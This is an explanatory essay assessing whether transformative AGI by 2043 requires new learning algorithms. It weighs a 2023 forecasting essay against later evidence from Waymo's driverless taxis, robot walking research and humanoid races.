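# Does transformative AGI by 2043 need new algorithms, and how likely are they?

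## The claim that general learning needs new algorithms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the whole range of work that people do, unlike a program built for one job such as chess or translation. Researchers disagree about how to define it, when it might come, and what it would take to build. Some expect today's methods to be enough, given sufficient computing power and data. Others think those methods lack something that human learning has, and that someone will have to invent it first.

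Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, argued in June 2023 that something is indeed missing. Their question was whether AI would be able to do nearly all human work, at human cost, by 2043. They thought that this would take a kind of general learning that the neural networks of the time did not have, and they gave 60% to the necessary algorithms being invented in time, the first of ten probabilities that they multiplied into a forecast below 1%. (An algorithm, in this debate, is a procedure by which a machine learns or acts, as distinct from the chips it runs on and the data it learns from.)

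The 60% estimate rests on two claims, either of which could be wrong independently of the other. The first is that new algorithms are needed, and the second is that they will probably, though far from certainly, arrive within twenty years. If existing methods are good enough, the estimate should be close to 100%. Otherwise, it should depend on how much those methods lack.

The 2023 essay was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change the funder's views on either the probability that AGI is developed by January 1, 2043, or the probability of an existential catastrophe if AGI is developed by 2070. The contest drew 135 submissions (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI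 Worldviews Contest*), and the essay is not among the six winners listed in Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023). That is weak evidence about whether its argument is right, because the funder wanted considerations that were new to it.

### What counts as transformative AGI

Schukraft and Favaloro used "AGI" to mean, roughly, AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically or strategically valuable tasks, at about the cost of human labour or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI" to distinguish it from weaker concepts also called AGI.

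Human-level intelligence alone would not meet the definition. A machine that could do whatever a good engineer, lawyer or nurse can do, but cost $1,000 an hour to run, would fail because people do the same work for far less. A system that could beat every mathematician and programmer alive but couldn't fit a pipe or look after a toddler would also fail, because physical and personal work is a large part of what people are paid for. So would a system that could learn any job but needed thirty years of training for each.

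An AI also can't qualify by directing human workers. When a reader suggested that an AI could hire people for the physical jobs, Sanders replied that nobody would say all work had been automated if the chief executive were an AI and everybody else still had to go to work.

The contest defined AGI strictly, but in a footnote Schukraft and Favaloro welcomed entries about related concepts such as human-level AI. They explained that AGI is hard to define precisely and that their real interest was the existential threat from advanced AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders kept to the strict wording and set the price at $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker. Sanders later said they would have given higher probabilities to a looser target, such as AI as smart as people or AI that more than doubled world output.

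Much of the argument about algorithms depends on the words "nearly all". A method that automated half of all jobs would change the world, but the other half might still need new algorithms.

### How current neural network methods work

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in numbers that represent something, such as the pixels of a picture or pieces of text, and puts out other numbers. It computes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result. A network with many layers is called "deep", which is where the term "deep learning" comes from. The pattern of connections between units is the network's architecture. Most large language models use the transformer, an architecture that Google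 researchers introduced in 2017.

Nobody sets the weights by hand. Engineers start with random values and define a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Then they apply gradient descent. The computer works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, with θ for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step:

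θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

A network with one weight shows how gradient descent works. Suppose the output is w times the input, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. With w = 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is 2 · (2 − 6) · 2 = −16, so a step of size 0.05 raises w by 0.8, to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. One more step reduces the error to about 2.07. Training a large model works in essentially the same way, with billions of weights and many more steps.

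Pre-training applies the procedure to a huge, general collection of data before anyone adapts the network to a task. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the piece that actually came next, so it is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 0.11 when p is 0.9. A network has to pick up grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning to predict text well. No human needs to label the data, because the correct answers are already in the text.

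Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error. The network acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The developer needs many attempts and a score for each, so both have to be inexpensive. Sanders used AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, as an example where both are. A computer can represent a Go board exactly and work out who has won, so the program can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. The board and rules inside the computer are a simulator, a model of the task in which a system can practise at little expense and be scored automatically. For most jobs, no simulator of that quality exists.

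Current neural network methods train deep networks by gradient descent, through pre-training on large datasets and through reinforcement learning. Scaling means improving such a system by adding computation, data or parameters while keeping the method much the same. Scaling has worked remarkably well, but with diminishing returns. As a hypothetical example, if a system's error fell with the tenth root of its training computation, halving the error would take about a thousand times the computation (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and halving it again would take about a million times the original amount. Eventually, the next improvement would cost more than anyone could pay. For the 2043 question, a breakthrough is a new method that achieves what scaling the old one could not achieve at a realistic cost.

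### The argument from stubborn tasks

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reasoned from cases. Walking robots, a computer simulation of a tiny worm, self-driving cars, the reading of medical scans and the unreliability of chatbots all seemed to them to follow the same pattern: a problem much narrower than general work, a long effort, often a great deal of money, and an unfinished result. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

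1. Tasks far easier than doing nearly all human work have resisted decades of effort and heavy spending.
2. The best explanation is that current neural network methods lack something that general learning requires.
3. AI that does nearly all human work would have to have it, because nobody can repeat such an effort for every task in the economy.
4. So transformative AGI by 2043 needs algorithms that did not exist in 2023.

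The third step matters more than it may seem. A sufficiently determined company can automate one hard task by brute effort. But if each occupation took ten billion dollars and fifteen years, automating a thousand would cost ten trillion dollars and require more specialists than exist. The definition of transformative AGI requires affordable training across nearly all tasks, so automating them one at a time at that price wouldn't meet it.

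Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit they cannot say what the missing ingredient is, or whether it is one thing or several. This weakens their claim less than it may seem to, because one can have good reason to think that a machine lacks a part without being able to describe the part. A forecaster who could specify the missing algorithm would also be well on the way to inventing it. But without a description of what is missing, it is hard to say what would count as having found it.

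Sanders also conceded, about the first step, that slow progress in the past is weak evidence of slow progress in the future, because every exponential curve looks flat early on. He still thought twenty years was a short time, because much easier problems were taking longer and AI researchers have often been overconfident. He granted that sceptics have also been overconfident in doubting things that later happened.

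Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat training machines faster than humans learn as a separate step. They reason that even with the right algorithms, a system that must act in the real world and wait for the consequences might take years to master each job, so someone must also find a way for machines to learn such jobs faster than people do.

### Four conditions on general learning

In place of a description of the missing algorithm, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders offer a description of what it would let a machine do. General learning, as they understand it, meets four conditions:

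- It copes with edge cases, the rare situations that training data hardly covers.
- It needs no giant dataset made for the particular task.
- It needs no accurate simulator of the task.
- It needs no decades of costly engineering for the particular task.

Edge cases matter because there are so many kinds of them. Suppose that a thousand kinds of odd situation each occur once in a million hours of work. Together they occur about once every thousand hours, which is often for a driver or a nurse, but a network trained on a million hours of records has seen each kind only about once. Engineers call these situations the long tail. People handle them mostly by working out what to do from general knowledge, without having seen the particular situation before.

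Developers usually make up for a learner that can't do this with data, simulators and engineering. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator. A company without one can collect enormous amounts of data, or pay specialists to find and patch the failures. Sanders gave teaching children to swim as an example of a job where these substitutes are not enough. He struggled to imagine how a program would become the world's best swimming instructor by trial and error on very many children at once. He acknowledged that this might be a failure of his imagination and suggested a way around the problem. A system might first become excellent at AI research, use that skill to become excellent at many other tasks, and then apply what it had learned to teaching swimming, without any child drowning in the process.

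His workaround shows that the conditions describe what is expensive now. "Decades of costly engineering" means decades of human engineers' time. If AI systems can write simulators, gather data and do the engineering themselves, a task may still need all of these things and yet be cheap to automate.

The condition on data covers only data "for the particular task". A language model needs a gigantic dataset, but that data is general, and developers collect it once. A model that could learn a new job from a manual and a few days of practice would meet the condition no matter how much text it had read beforehand. People also draw on earlier learning. Sanders remarked that self-driving systems were learning to drive more slowly than teenagers do, and a reader objected that teenagers have spent years learning to recognise objects before they first drive. A central question in the dispute is whether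 broad pre-training can give a model what those years give a teenager. If it can, current methods may come to meet all four conditions without a new kind of learning.

### Other reasons why a task may resist

The argument's weakest step is inferring that a task has not been automated because an algorithm is missing. The cause could also be a lack of computation, data, measurement, hardware or permission.

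Computation is the most awkward of these for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, because algorithms and computation can substitute for each other. Soon after the essay came out, critics asked what the 60% was a probability of, and whether it left a 40% chance that no amount of computing power would be enough. Sanders answered that the 40% covered worlds in which, by 2043, nobody has algorithms that can learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". This qualification changes the claim a good deal. One critic guessed that the machine learning of 2013, with much more computation and a lot of fiddling, could have done more or less everything that the machine learning of 2023 could do. Another imagined a training run of 10⁵⁰ arithmetic operations on physically impossible chips, and gave the algorithms of 2013 a 50% chance of producing AGI under those conditions and those of 2023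 an 80% chance. These are guesses about an experiment that nobody can run, but they illustrate why it is hard to judge whether a task needs new algorithms. When existing algorithms fail at a task with the computing power of their day, observers can't see how easy it would have been with more.

A company may have a method that would work but lack the recordings to train it, or have the recordings but no cheap way to tell a good performance from a bad one. Sanders himself noted that driving simulations are imperfect and that judging whether a manoeuvre was safe takes paid human supervisors, so adding processors does not solve driving overnight as it can solve Go. He offered this as a reason to expect slow learning, but it is equally a reason to doubt that the missing piece is an algorithm. Elsewhere he wrote that the world did not yet have "the algorithms and data" for AGI, without saying how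 much of the gap each accounts for.

In principle, hardware can be tested separately by having a person control the robot. Sanders observed that remotely operated robots are rare, although plenty of people around the world would gladly control one for a dollar an hour. He concluded that robot bodies are not yet good enough for most human jobs. He may well be right, but if so, robots are poor evidence about learning. A robot controlled by a person already has general intelligence, so if it still isn't worth using, the problem is its hands, sensors, link to the operator or price.

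Permission covers law, liability, professional rules and public trust. A machine that does a job as well as a person may stay out of use because a regulator has not approved it or nobody will insure it, and outside observers could easily mistake this for a technical failure.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also risk counting the same failure several times, because their forecast treats computing cost, robots, chip production and regulation separately from algorithms. One critic pointed out that they had explained the slow progress of self-driving cars by poor algorithms and also, by implication, by too little computing power. Either would be enough to explain it, so it is unclear why the same slow progress should also be evidence for a further obstacle, the slowness of real-world training. To support the claim about algorithms, a case has to show slow progress that the other causes don't explain.

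When a stubborn task from the essay's list is solved, the best evidence of whether it needed a new algorithm is often how it was solved. If a method that had failed succeeds once engineers give it more data or more processors, then what was missing was data or processors. If years of added data and processors achieve little and a new method then solves the problem quickly, the missing piece was an algorithm. The task may also be solved only through the long, expensive, specialised effort that general learning is supposed to make unnecessary. This outcome is harder to interpret, because it is a success for automation but doesn't count against the claim that general learning needs new algorithms.

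### Three sizes of breakthrough

The claim that general learning needs new algorithms ranges from nearly trivial to very bold, depending on how large a change must be to count as a new algorithm.

The smallest change that might count as a new algorithm is a better training recipe. Developers keep the network and the learning rule but change the mix of data, the order of the training stages, the reward, or how people rate the answers. If this counts as new, the claim is almost certainly true, since hardly anyone supposes that the exact recipes of 2023 would have produced a machine that could do nearly all human work. But the need for new recipes is not much of an obstacle, because developers revise them with every model. A 60% probability of finding useful new ones within twenty years would be far too low.

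A new architecture or training method within deep learning, such as the transformer, is a larger change. Another example would be a reliable way for a network to keep learning lasting skills on the job after its main training ends. The claim that general learning needs a change of this size is substantive, and it could be true. Repeated failure at edge cases in the stubborn tasks, despite more data and computation, is what one would expect if the method itself were the limit. The claim could also be false if scaling and better recipes turn out to be enough. How likely such an invention is by 2043 depends mainly on how often inventions of this size have come before and on whether AI systems can help find them.

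The largest change the claim could require is replacing neural networks with systems that don't learn by gradient descent. The stubborn tasks give this version little support, because they may show that networks have fallen short so far, but not that every possible network would. If this version were true, 60% would seem high, because researchers would have to find a replacement for neural networks, bring it up to the level of the old methods and then take it well beyond them within two decades.

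The boundaries between the three sizes are blurry. AlphaZero combined a neural network with a search through possible moves, a technique much older than deep learning, and a similar combination could count as any of the three. A change that makes training a thousand times cheaper may also look like only an efficiency gain, yet allow training runs that no budget could have covered before.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not specify which of these sizes they meant. They wrote of "fundamental" algorithmic improvements, which seems to rule out a mere change of recipe, and they deliberately kept each step of the forecast general to avoid tying it to one kind of technology. This protects the forecast from being wrong about details, but it also makes the claim hard to refute, because any system that succeeds will contain something new since 2023 that a defender can point to. The fairest version to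 test is the middle-sized one, that more scale and better recipes will not be enough at realistic cost and that one or more advances on the order of the transformer have to come first.

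## Self-driving cars and rare situations on the road

Most adults can learn to drive in a few months, but by 2023 engineers had spent decades trying to get machines to do it. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed 31 forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive, the oldest from 1940. They graded 27 as overoptimistic and the other four as not yet decided.

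The list is somewhat less damning than it looks. Between 2015 and 2023, Tesla's chief executive alone made eight of the 31 forecasts. The grades also depend on what the forecasters meant. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that some of them meant cars widely available or on sale, and acknowledged that some forecasts might count as true if taxi pilots qualified. In 2014, for example, a director of the Google project that became Waymo gave a date between 2017 and 2020, and Waymo did open a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Still, most people had imagined more than one service in one city, and the forecasters as a group were plainly too early.

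Companies and investors had spent about $100 billion on self-driving cars in a decade. Uber gave up its self-driving work in 2020, and Lyft did so in 2021. Argo AI, backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022. Alphabet had plenty of cash but had turned to outside investors to help fund Waymo, which was valued at $30 billion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that nobody was better placed to judge the technology than its funders, many of whom were pulling out.

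Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explained the slow progress of self-driving cars partly by contrasting them with AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing 44 million games in nine hours. At about 1,360 games a second, even a very inefficient learner could overtake people. Car companies could not practise at that speed, and they needed large fleets, billions of dollars and years of driving to collect their training data. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it "not obvious" that AI drivers would match people in cost and quality even by 2043.

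### Driverless services in 2026

Waymo grew quickly after the essay came out. In March 2026 it announced 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US cities, ten times the number in May 2024 (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). It reached 14 cities in early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and 15 by the end of October (Infobae, 2026, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*). In California alone, Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week in September, according to the regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

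Waymo is still small compared with Uber. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, while Uber's drivers and couriers completed roughly 900 times as many trips. Tesla also runs a robotaxi service in Austin but, as of March 2026, lacked the permits for fully driverless operation in California. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide sell rides outside the United States. Waymo is the only operator in the US crash data that also publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for the others, and most of what follows is about Waymo.

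Investors have changed their minds too, valuing Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026, about four times the figure that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took as a bad sign. If the earlier valuation was evidence about the technology, this one should count too. But Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that Other Bets, the Alphabet division that contains Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division has other businesses, including internet access, so the loss isn't all Waymo's. Still, the loss leaves open whether a driverless taxi can yet do the job as cheaply as a human driver, which the definition of transformative AGI requires.

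### Crashes compared with human drivers

US operators of self-driving cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo divides its reported crashes by its driverless miles and compares this rate with the rate for human drivers in the same areas, based on police records and mileage. The comparison gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Over 271.3 million miles to the end of June 2026, its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

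The second figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A 95% interval for a random count of three runs from roughly 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could plausibly be between 85% and 99%. For all injury crashes, the counts are about 183 for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers, and the same calculation gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. These intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not for errors in the human benchmark, which for injury crashes includes an adjustment for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police.

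The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, reached a similar conclusion from older data in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, who covered 222 billion miles in the same places. Chance variation in the count of 64 gives an interval of about 59% to 75% for this reduction. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

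Critics can point to several ways the comparison favors driverless cars. A car without passengers has fewer people in it to hurt, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat, and Waymo's airbag crashes are also down by 82%. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. An insurance-claims study over 25.3 million miles made a tougher comparison, with people driving recent models. It found 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

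Waymo's figures cover only surface streets in cities with little or no snow, and the company has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Within those limits, it is hard to argue that its cars drive less safely than people.

Crash statistics don't show whether driverless cars understand rare situations, because a confused car can often avoid a crash by stopping. Jang found that when driverless cars collided with vehicles travelling in the same direction beside them, 65% of the driverless cars were stationary at impact, against 6% of human-driven vehicles in that position. This doesn't prove that the driverless cars were confused, since a stationary car may be waiting at a light.

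### How the cars learn and drive

A Waymo car senses the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Its software combines this data with a map the company made in advance. Neural networks identify the objects around the car, predict where they will go, and help choose a path. The computer then steers and brakes, and repeats the process many times a second.

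The prediction step resembles a language model's. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo researchers trained transformers on about 500,000 hours of driving to predict the movements of several road users together, including the car's own, step by step. They found that performance improved as a power law of the computation used in training. In symbols, the error falls roughly as

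L(C) ≈ a · C^(−b)

where C is the computation and a and b are constants that the researchers estimate from their results. This is the relationship that language-model developers had found earlier, and it counts against the idea that the method had simply stopped improving. The researchers also tried training on the recorded behaviour of other vehicles. That could make data much cheaper, since a car with sensors passes many human drivers in an hour and each of them demonstrates how to drive.

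More data does not help equally everywhere. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a smaller, independent experiment in which researchers trained one network to imitate recorded driving and another by reinforcement learning, then tested both in a simulator. The imitating network's gains approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. Even a steady power law describes average error, to which rare situations contribute little. A kind of event that occurs once in a million hours has only about a 40% chance of appearing in 500,000 hours of recordings, so a network could predict ordinary traffic almost perfectly without ever having seen such an event.

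Waymo uses simulation to get around this. Waymo (2026) reports that its software has driven billions of virtual miles. Engineers can take a real encounter, change the speed of one car or move a pedestrian, and run it again as often as they like. An ordinary simulator like this starts from what the fleet has recorded, which is a weakness when the aim is to prepare for situations the fleet has never met.

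In February 2026 the company introduced the Waymo World Model, a neural network that generates artificial camera and lidar data. In one demonstration, the simulation begins with a real encounter with a car driving the wrong way and continues with generated images. According to The Decoder, the model adapts Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a huge, varied collection of videos. Waymo's engineers can thus use what Genie 3 learned from videos unrelated to Waymo to create road scenes that no Waymo car has recorded.

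Waymo's World Model uses broad pre-training, a current method, to supply rare cases that task-specific data lacks. This bears directly on whether general learning needs new algorithms. It is too early to say how much the model helps. Waymo's cars had covered nearly 200 million driverless miles when the company announced it, so most of the safety record came before it. Generated scenes may be wrong in ways that matter, and someone still has to decide what good driving would have been in each of them.

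When the software cannot resolve a situation, it can send a question to a remote worker. The worker supplies information, such as what an obstruction is, and the software continues driving. Hubbard counted 161,824 of these remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. Many of the stops may be trivial, but Waymo's cars have an injury crash only about once in 1.5 million miles, so the fleet gets human help thousands of times for each crash that injures someone.

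### School buses, a blackout and an ambulance

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out, so that children can cross. In autumn 2025, the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had repeatedly passed such buses, including several times after Waymo had changed its software to prevent this. Waymo issued a software recall in December. Liberal.gr reported that by March 2026, NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board were investigating.

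The rule about school buses is short and easy to code, but applying it is harder. The bus may be on the far side of a wide road or half hidden behind a truck, and the car has to keep waiting even when the traffic around it starts to move. Violations continued after the first software change, as one would expect if engineers had fixed some versions of the situation and missed others.

The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 exposed a different weakness, the cars' reliance on remote workers. Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets, some at intersections. Waymo later explained that its software treats a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker. So many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could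 proceed more decisively.

Remote help works when rare situations occur independently, because a small staff can deal with each as it comes. In a blackout, the whole fleet meets the same rare situation within minutes. Most human drivers who have never seen every traffic light in a district go dark can work out without help that they should slow down and take turns.

Failures like these can do harm without appearing in the crash data. In March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin for about two minutes during a mass shooting. A reposted Verge article (2026) cites this as an example of the kind of incident that federal crash reports seldom include.

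After the blackout, Waymo gave its cars a missing piece of information and adjusted when they ask for help, a manual fix for one kind of event. The school-bus fix is harder to classify because a software update may contain a new rule, new training examples, or both. Waymo did not announce a new learning method in either case. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected engineers to patch rare situations one by one like this, but the cars have progressed further with such patches than their 2023 essay suggested.

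### Driving and the four conditions

Waymo partly meets the condition on edge cases. Its fleet is large enough to regularly encounter pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and other drivers running red lights, and the low crash rates show that the cars usually handle these dangers. The rarer the situation, the more the service depends on stopping the car, on remote workers and on later fixes.

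Waymo's success does not meet the conditions on data and simulators. The 500,000 hours of recordings are data for one task, and Waymo describes simulation as central to its safety work. General learning is supposed to work without either. The simulator has weakened the contrast with AlphaZero, since virtual miles are easy to generate, but judging whether a driver was right to edge past a stopped delivery van is still much harder than scoring a game of chess.

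The condition on engineering effort is more debatable. Waymo's project began in 2009 and took eleven years to open its first public driverless service. Expansion then became faster, going from 10 cities to 15 between March and October 2026. Much of the original work evidently carries over to new places. But the cars still drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped, as analysts noted in Quartz (2026). Waymo also halted freeway driving for more than two months in the middle of 2026 before gradually resuming it.

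The first step of the argument from stubborn tasks is therefore somewhat weaker, because driverless cars that are safer than the average human driver now operate in many cities. They came from deep networks, more data and a great deal of engineering, with no public sign that anyone first had to invent a different kind of learning. The third step has weakened much less, because a company that needs seventeen years and many billions of dollars to automate one occupation hasn't shown that it could do the same for a thousand others.

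### Fifty hours with a parent

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its writer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a Florida licence and had gone more than 14 years without an accident. At an average of 15 miles an hour, Waymo's 271 million miles would take about 18 million hours. On that rough estimate, the fleet has driven about 360,000 times as long as the writer's 50 supervised hours, not counting any simulation.

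A sixteen-year-old who has been awake for 14 hours a day since birth has had about 80,000 hours of experience. If we count all of it to address the objection about teenagers' earlier learning, the fleet's advantage in experience shrinks from 360,000 times to about 220 times. The 500,000 hours of recordings in Waymo's scaling study equal only about six such childhoods. A new driver is also the wrong standard of skill, because beginners crash more than experienced drivers, and Waymo's cars do better than the average across both groups.

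The objection removes most of the apparent gap, but it also shows that the cars lack learning that carries over to other tasks. A teenager's 80,000 hours of childhood also prepare them to cook, look after a baby or work in a shop, whereas Waymo's recordings mainly teach driving. Genie 3 learned more as a child does, because Google DeepMind trained it on general video before Waymo adapted it.

Waymo's planned services in London and Tokyo will test how well its software adapts to unfamiliar roads. Traffic in both cities drives on the left, and the signs, road layouts and habits of other drivers differ from those in Phoenix. An experienced American driver adapts to such changes within days. If Waymo's software needs only a little local data and a few fixes, its earlier training has given it much of this ability. If each country requires another large fleet and years of engineering, the software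 still lacks it, however safe the cars eventually become there.

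## Robots that walk and handle objects, and the simulated worm

A robot on two legs has to keep balancing even to stand still, so it can't simply stop when its software is unsure, as a driverless car usually can. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it a bad sign that walking was still hard for robots, since ants walk quickly over rough ground with about 250,000 neurons and hardly any practice.

In 2023, by their account, the leading walking robots did not use neural networks. Boston Dynamics, which had worked on legged machines for thirty years, relied on control theory. Its engineers wrote equations for how the robot's body moves, and a computer used them to calculate, many times a second, the joint forces that would keep the robot upright and on course. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, did use neural networks, but it could only shuffle slowly across a room, and its software also contained a lot of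 task-specific engineering.

A DeepMind result pointed the other way. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained miniature humanoids with 20 powered joints to play one-against-one football on a 5-by-4-metre pitch. The robots walked at 0.57 metres a second, nearly three times as fast as with the hand-written controller available for the same model, and got up after a fall in 0.93 seconds instead of 2.52.

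The researchers first trained one network to get up from the ground and another to score against an untrained opponent. Then they combined the two skills in a single network, which improved by playing against earlier copies of itself. When they tried to teach everything at once, the robot either rolled along the ground or stood upright and never learned to score.

All the training took place in a simulator, and the network then controlled real robots without further training. In one test, the robot had ten seconds to get up and score. It succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 on the real pitch. With so few attempts, that gap could easily be chance, so the simulator seems to have matched reality well enough.

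Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were not much impressed, because the robots often tripped, were slow compared with animals of their size, and depended on an accurate simulation. The robots also relied on motion-capture cameras around the pitch for the positions of the ball and both players.

### How a robot learns to walk

Developers of walking robots now commonly use a training method that was already available when the essay came out. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) used it in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. They simulated thousands of copies of the robot at once on a single graphics processor, the kind of chip also used to train neural networks.

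At each step, the network receives the robot's speed and tilt, the positions of its joints, its last action and 108 measurements of the height of the ground nearby. It outputs a target position for every joint, and a simple controller turns the targets into forces. The simulator then computes what happens next and awards a score. Rudin and colleagues built the score from nine weighted terms. The main ones reward the robot for moving at the commanded speed and in the commanded direction, and others subtract points for large forces, jerky movements and collisions. One term encourages longer steps, which makes the walk look better, but none specifies a gait, so the network has to find one.

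The robots start training on easy terrain. A robot that crosses its patch moves on to a harder one, with steps of 5 to 20 centimetres or slopes of up to 25 degrees. A robot that covers less than half the distance it should have goes back to an easier patch. About every half-second of simulated time, a reinforcement-learning algorithm uses the pooled experience of all the robots to adjust the network they share.

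A network trained this way could easily learn to exploit the quirks of one simulator and then fall over in the real world. Rudin and colleagues therefore varied the physics. They drew a different coefficient of friction for each robot, between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the sensor readings and shoved every robot sideways or forwards every ten seconds. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that maximise

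J(θ) = E_φ [ Σ_t γ^t · r_t ]

where r_t is the reward at step t, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E_φ is the average over the randomly drawn conditions φ. The network isn't told how slippery the floor is, so it has to learn a way of walking that works over the whole range. If the real floor and the real robot fall somewhere within that range, the walk should work there too. ANYmal's springy motors were too complicated to simulate well with ordinary equations, so the researchers used a second neural network to predict their forces.

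Training took less than four minutes for flat ground and less than twenty for uneven ground. At one setting the researchers tested, a full run had 1,500 updates, each using 98,304 steps of experience. Each step lasts a fiftieth of a second, so the run contains about 34 days of walking. The trained network then controlled a real ANYmal.

The main advance was faster training. Earlier projects had taken between 12 and 120 hours to train four-legged robots for rough ground. Rudin and colleagues used a modified version of proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017, and gained most of their speed by running both the physics simulation and the learning on the same chip. Walking improved because simulated experience became faster to generate. If walking had required a new kind of learning, faster simulation should have helped much less.

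### Races and records

In April 2025, humanoid robots ran a half-marathon in Beijing for the first time. Only six of the 21 finished, and the winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. A year later, Lightning, a robot built by the phone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026). The human record is about 57 minutes.

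The race was partly a show. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) reported that teams could pick up robots that fell, and that Lightning had to be lifted off the road after a collision near the finish. About 40% of the robots navigated the course on their own, and people steered the rest by remote control. Still, the race was timed over a fixed distance, so the result is better evidence than a promotional film, where the company can choose its best take.

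Another Honor robot, steered remotely, finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. That was only about two minutes faster than Lightning, so navigating without a human seems to have added little time on a course closed to traffic. Much of the improvement since 2025 may have come from better machines. One of Honor's engineers said running faster would bring benefits such as more reliable structures and better cooling.

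By August 2026, robots were also sprinting faster than humans. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a Tiangong Ultra robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, against Usain Bolt's 9.58, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper. A sprint on an indoor track is weak evidence that a robot can walk through a cluttered kitchen, but these robots can clearly do more than shuffle across a room.

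Robot bodies have improved enough to weaken one of the other explanations for slow progress, that legs and motors were not good enough. Hands have not improved as much, and most physical jobs depend on them.

### Why handling objects is harder to simulate

A simulator for walking has to accurately model the robot's body and the contact between its feet and the ground. A simulator for household work would also have to model towels that fold, bags that sag, cables that tangle and jars whose lids stick. Whether a grip holds can depend on friction over a few square millimetres of fingertip, so a small error in the simulated physics may turn a successful grip into a failed one.

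Handling objects is also harder to score than walking. Rudin and colleagues could use the same nine scoring terms for every kind of ground, because the aim was always to move as commanded. Folding a shirt and clearing a table need different scores, and someone has to write each one or train a model to judge the results. Even when training in simulation worked for hands, it was slow. Rudin and colleagues report that OpenAI's robot hand needed several months of training to solve a Rubik's cube, while their own robot learned to walk in twenty minutes.

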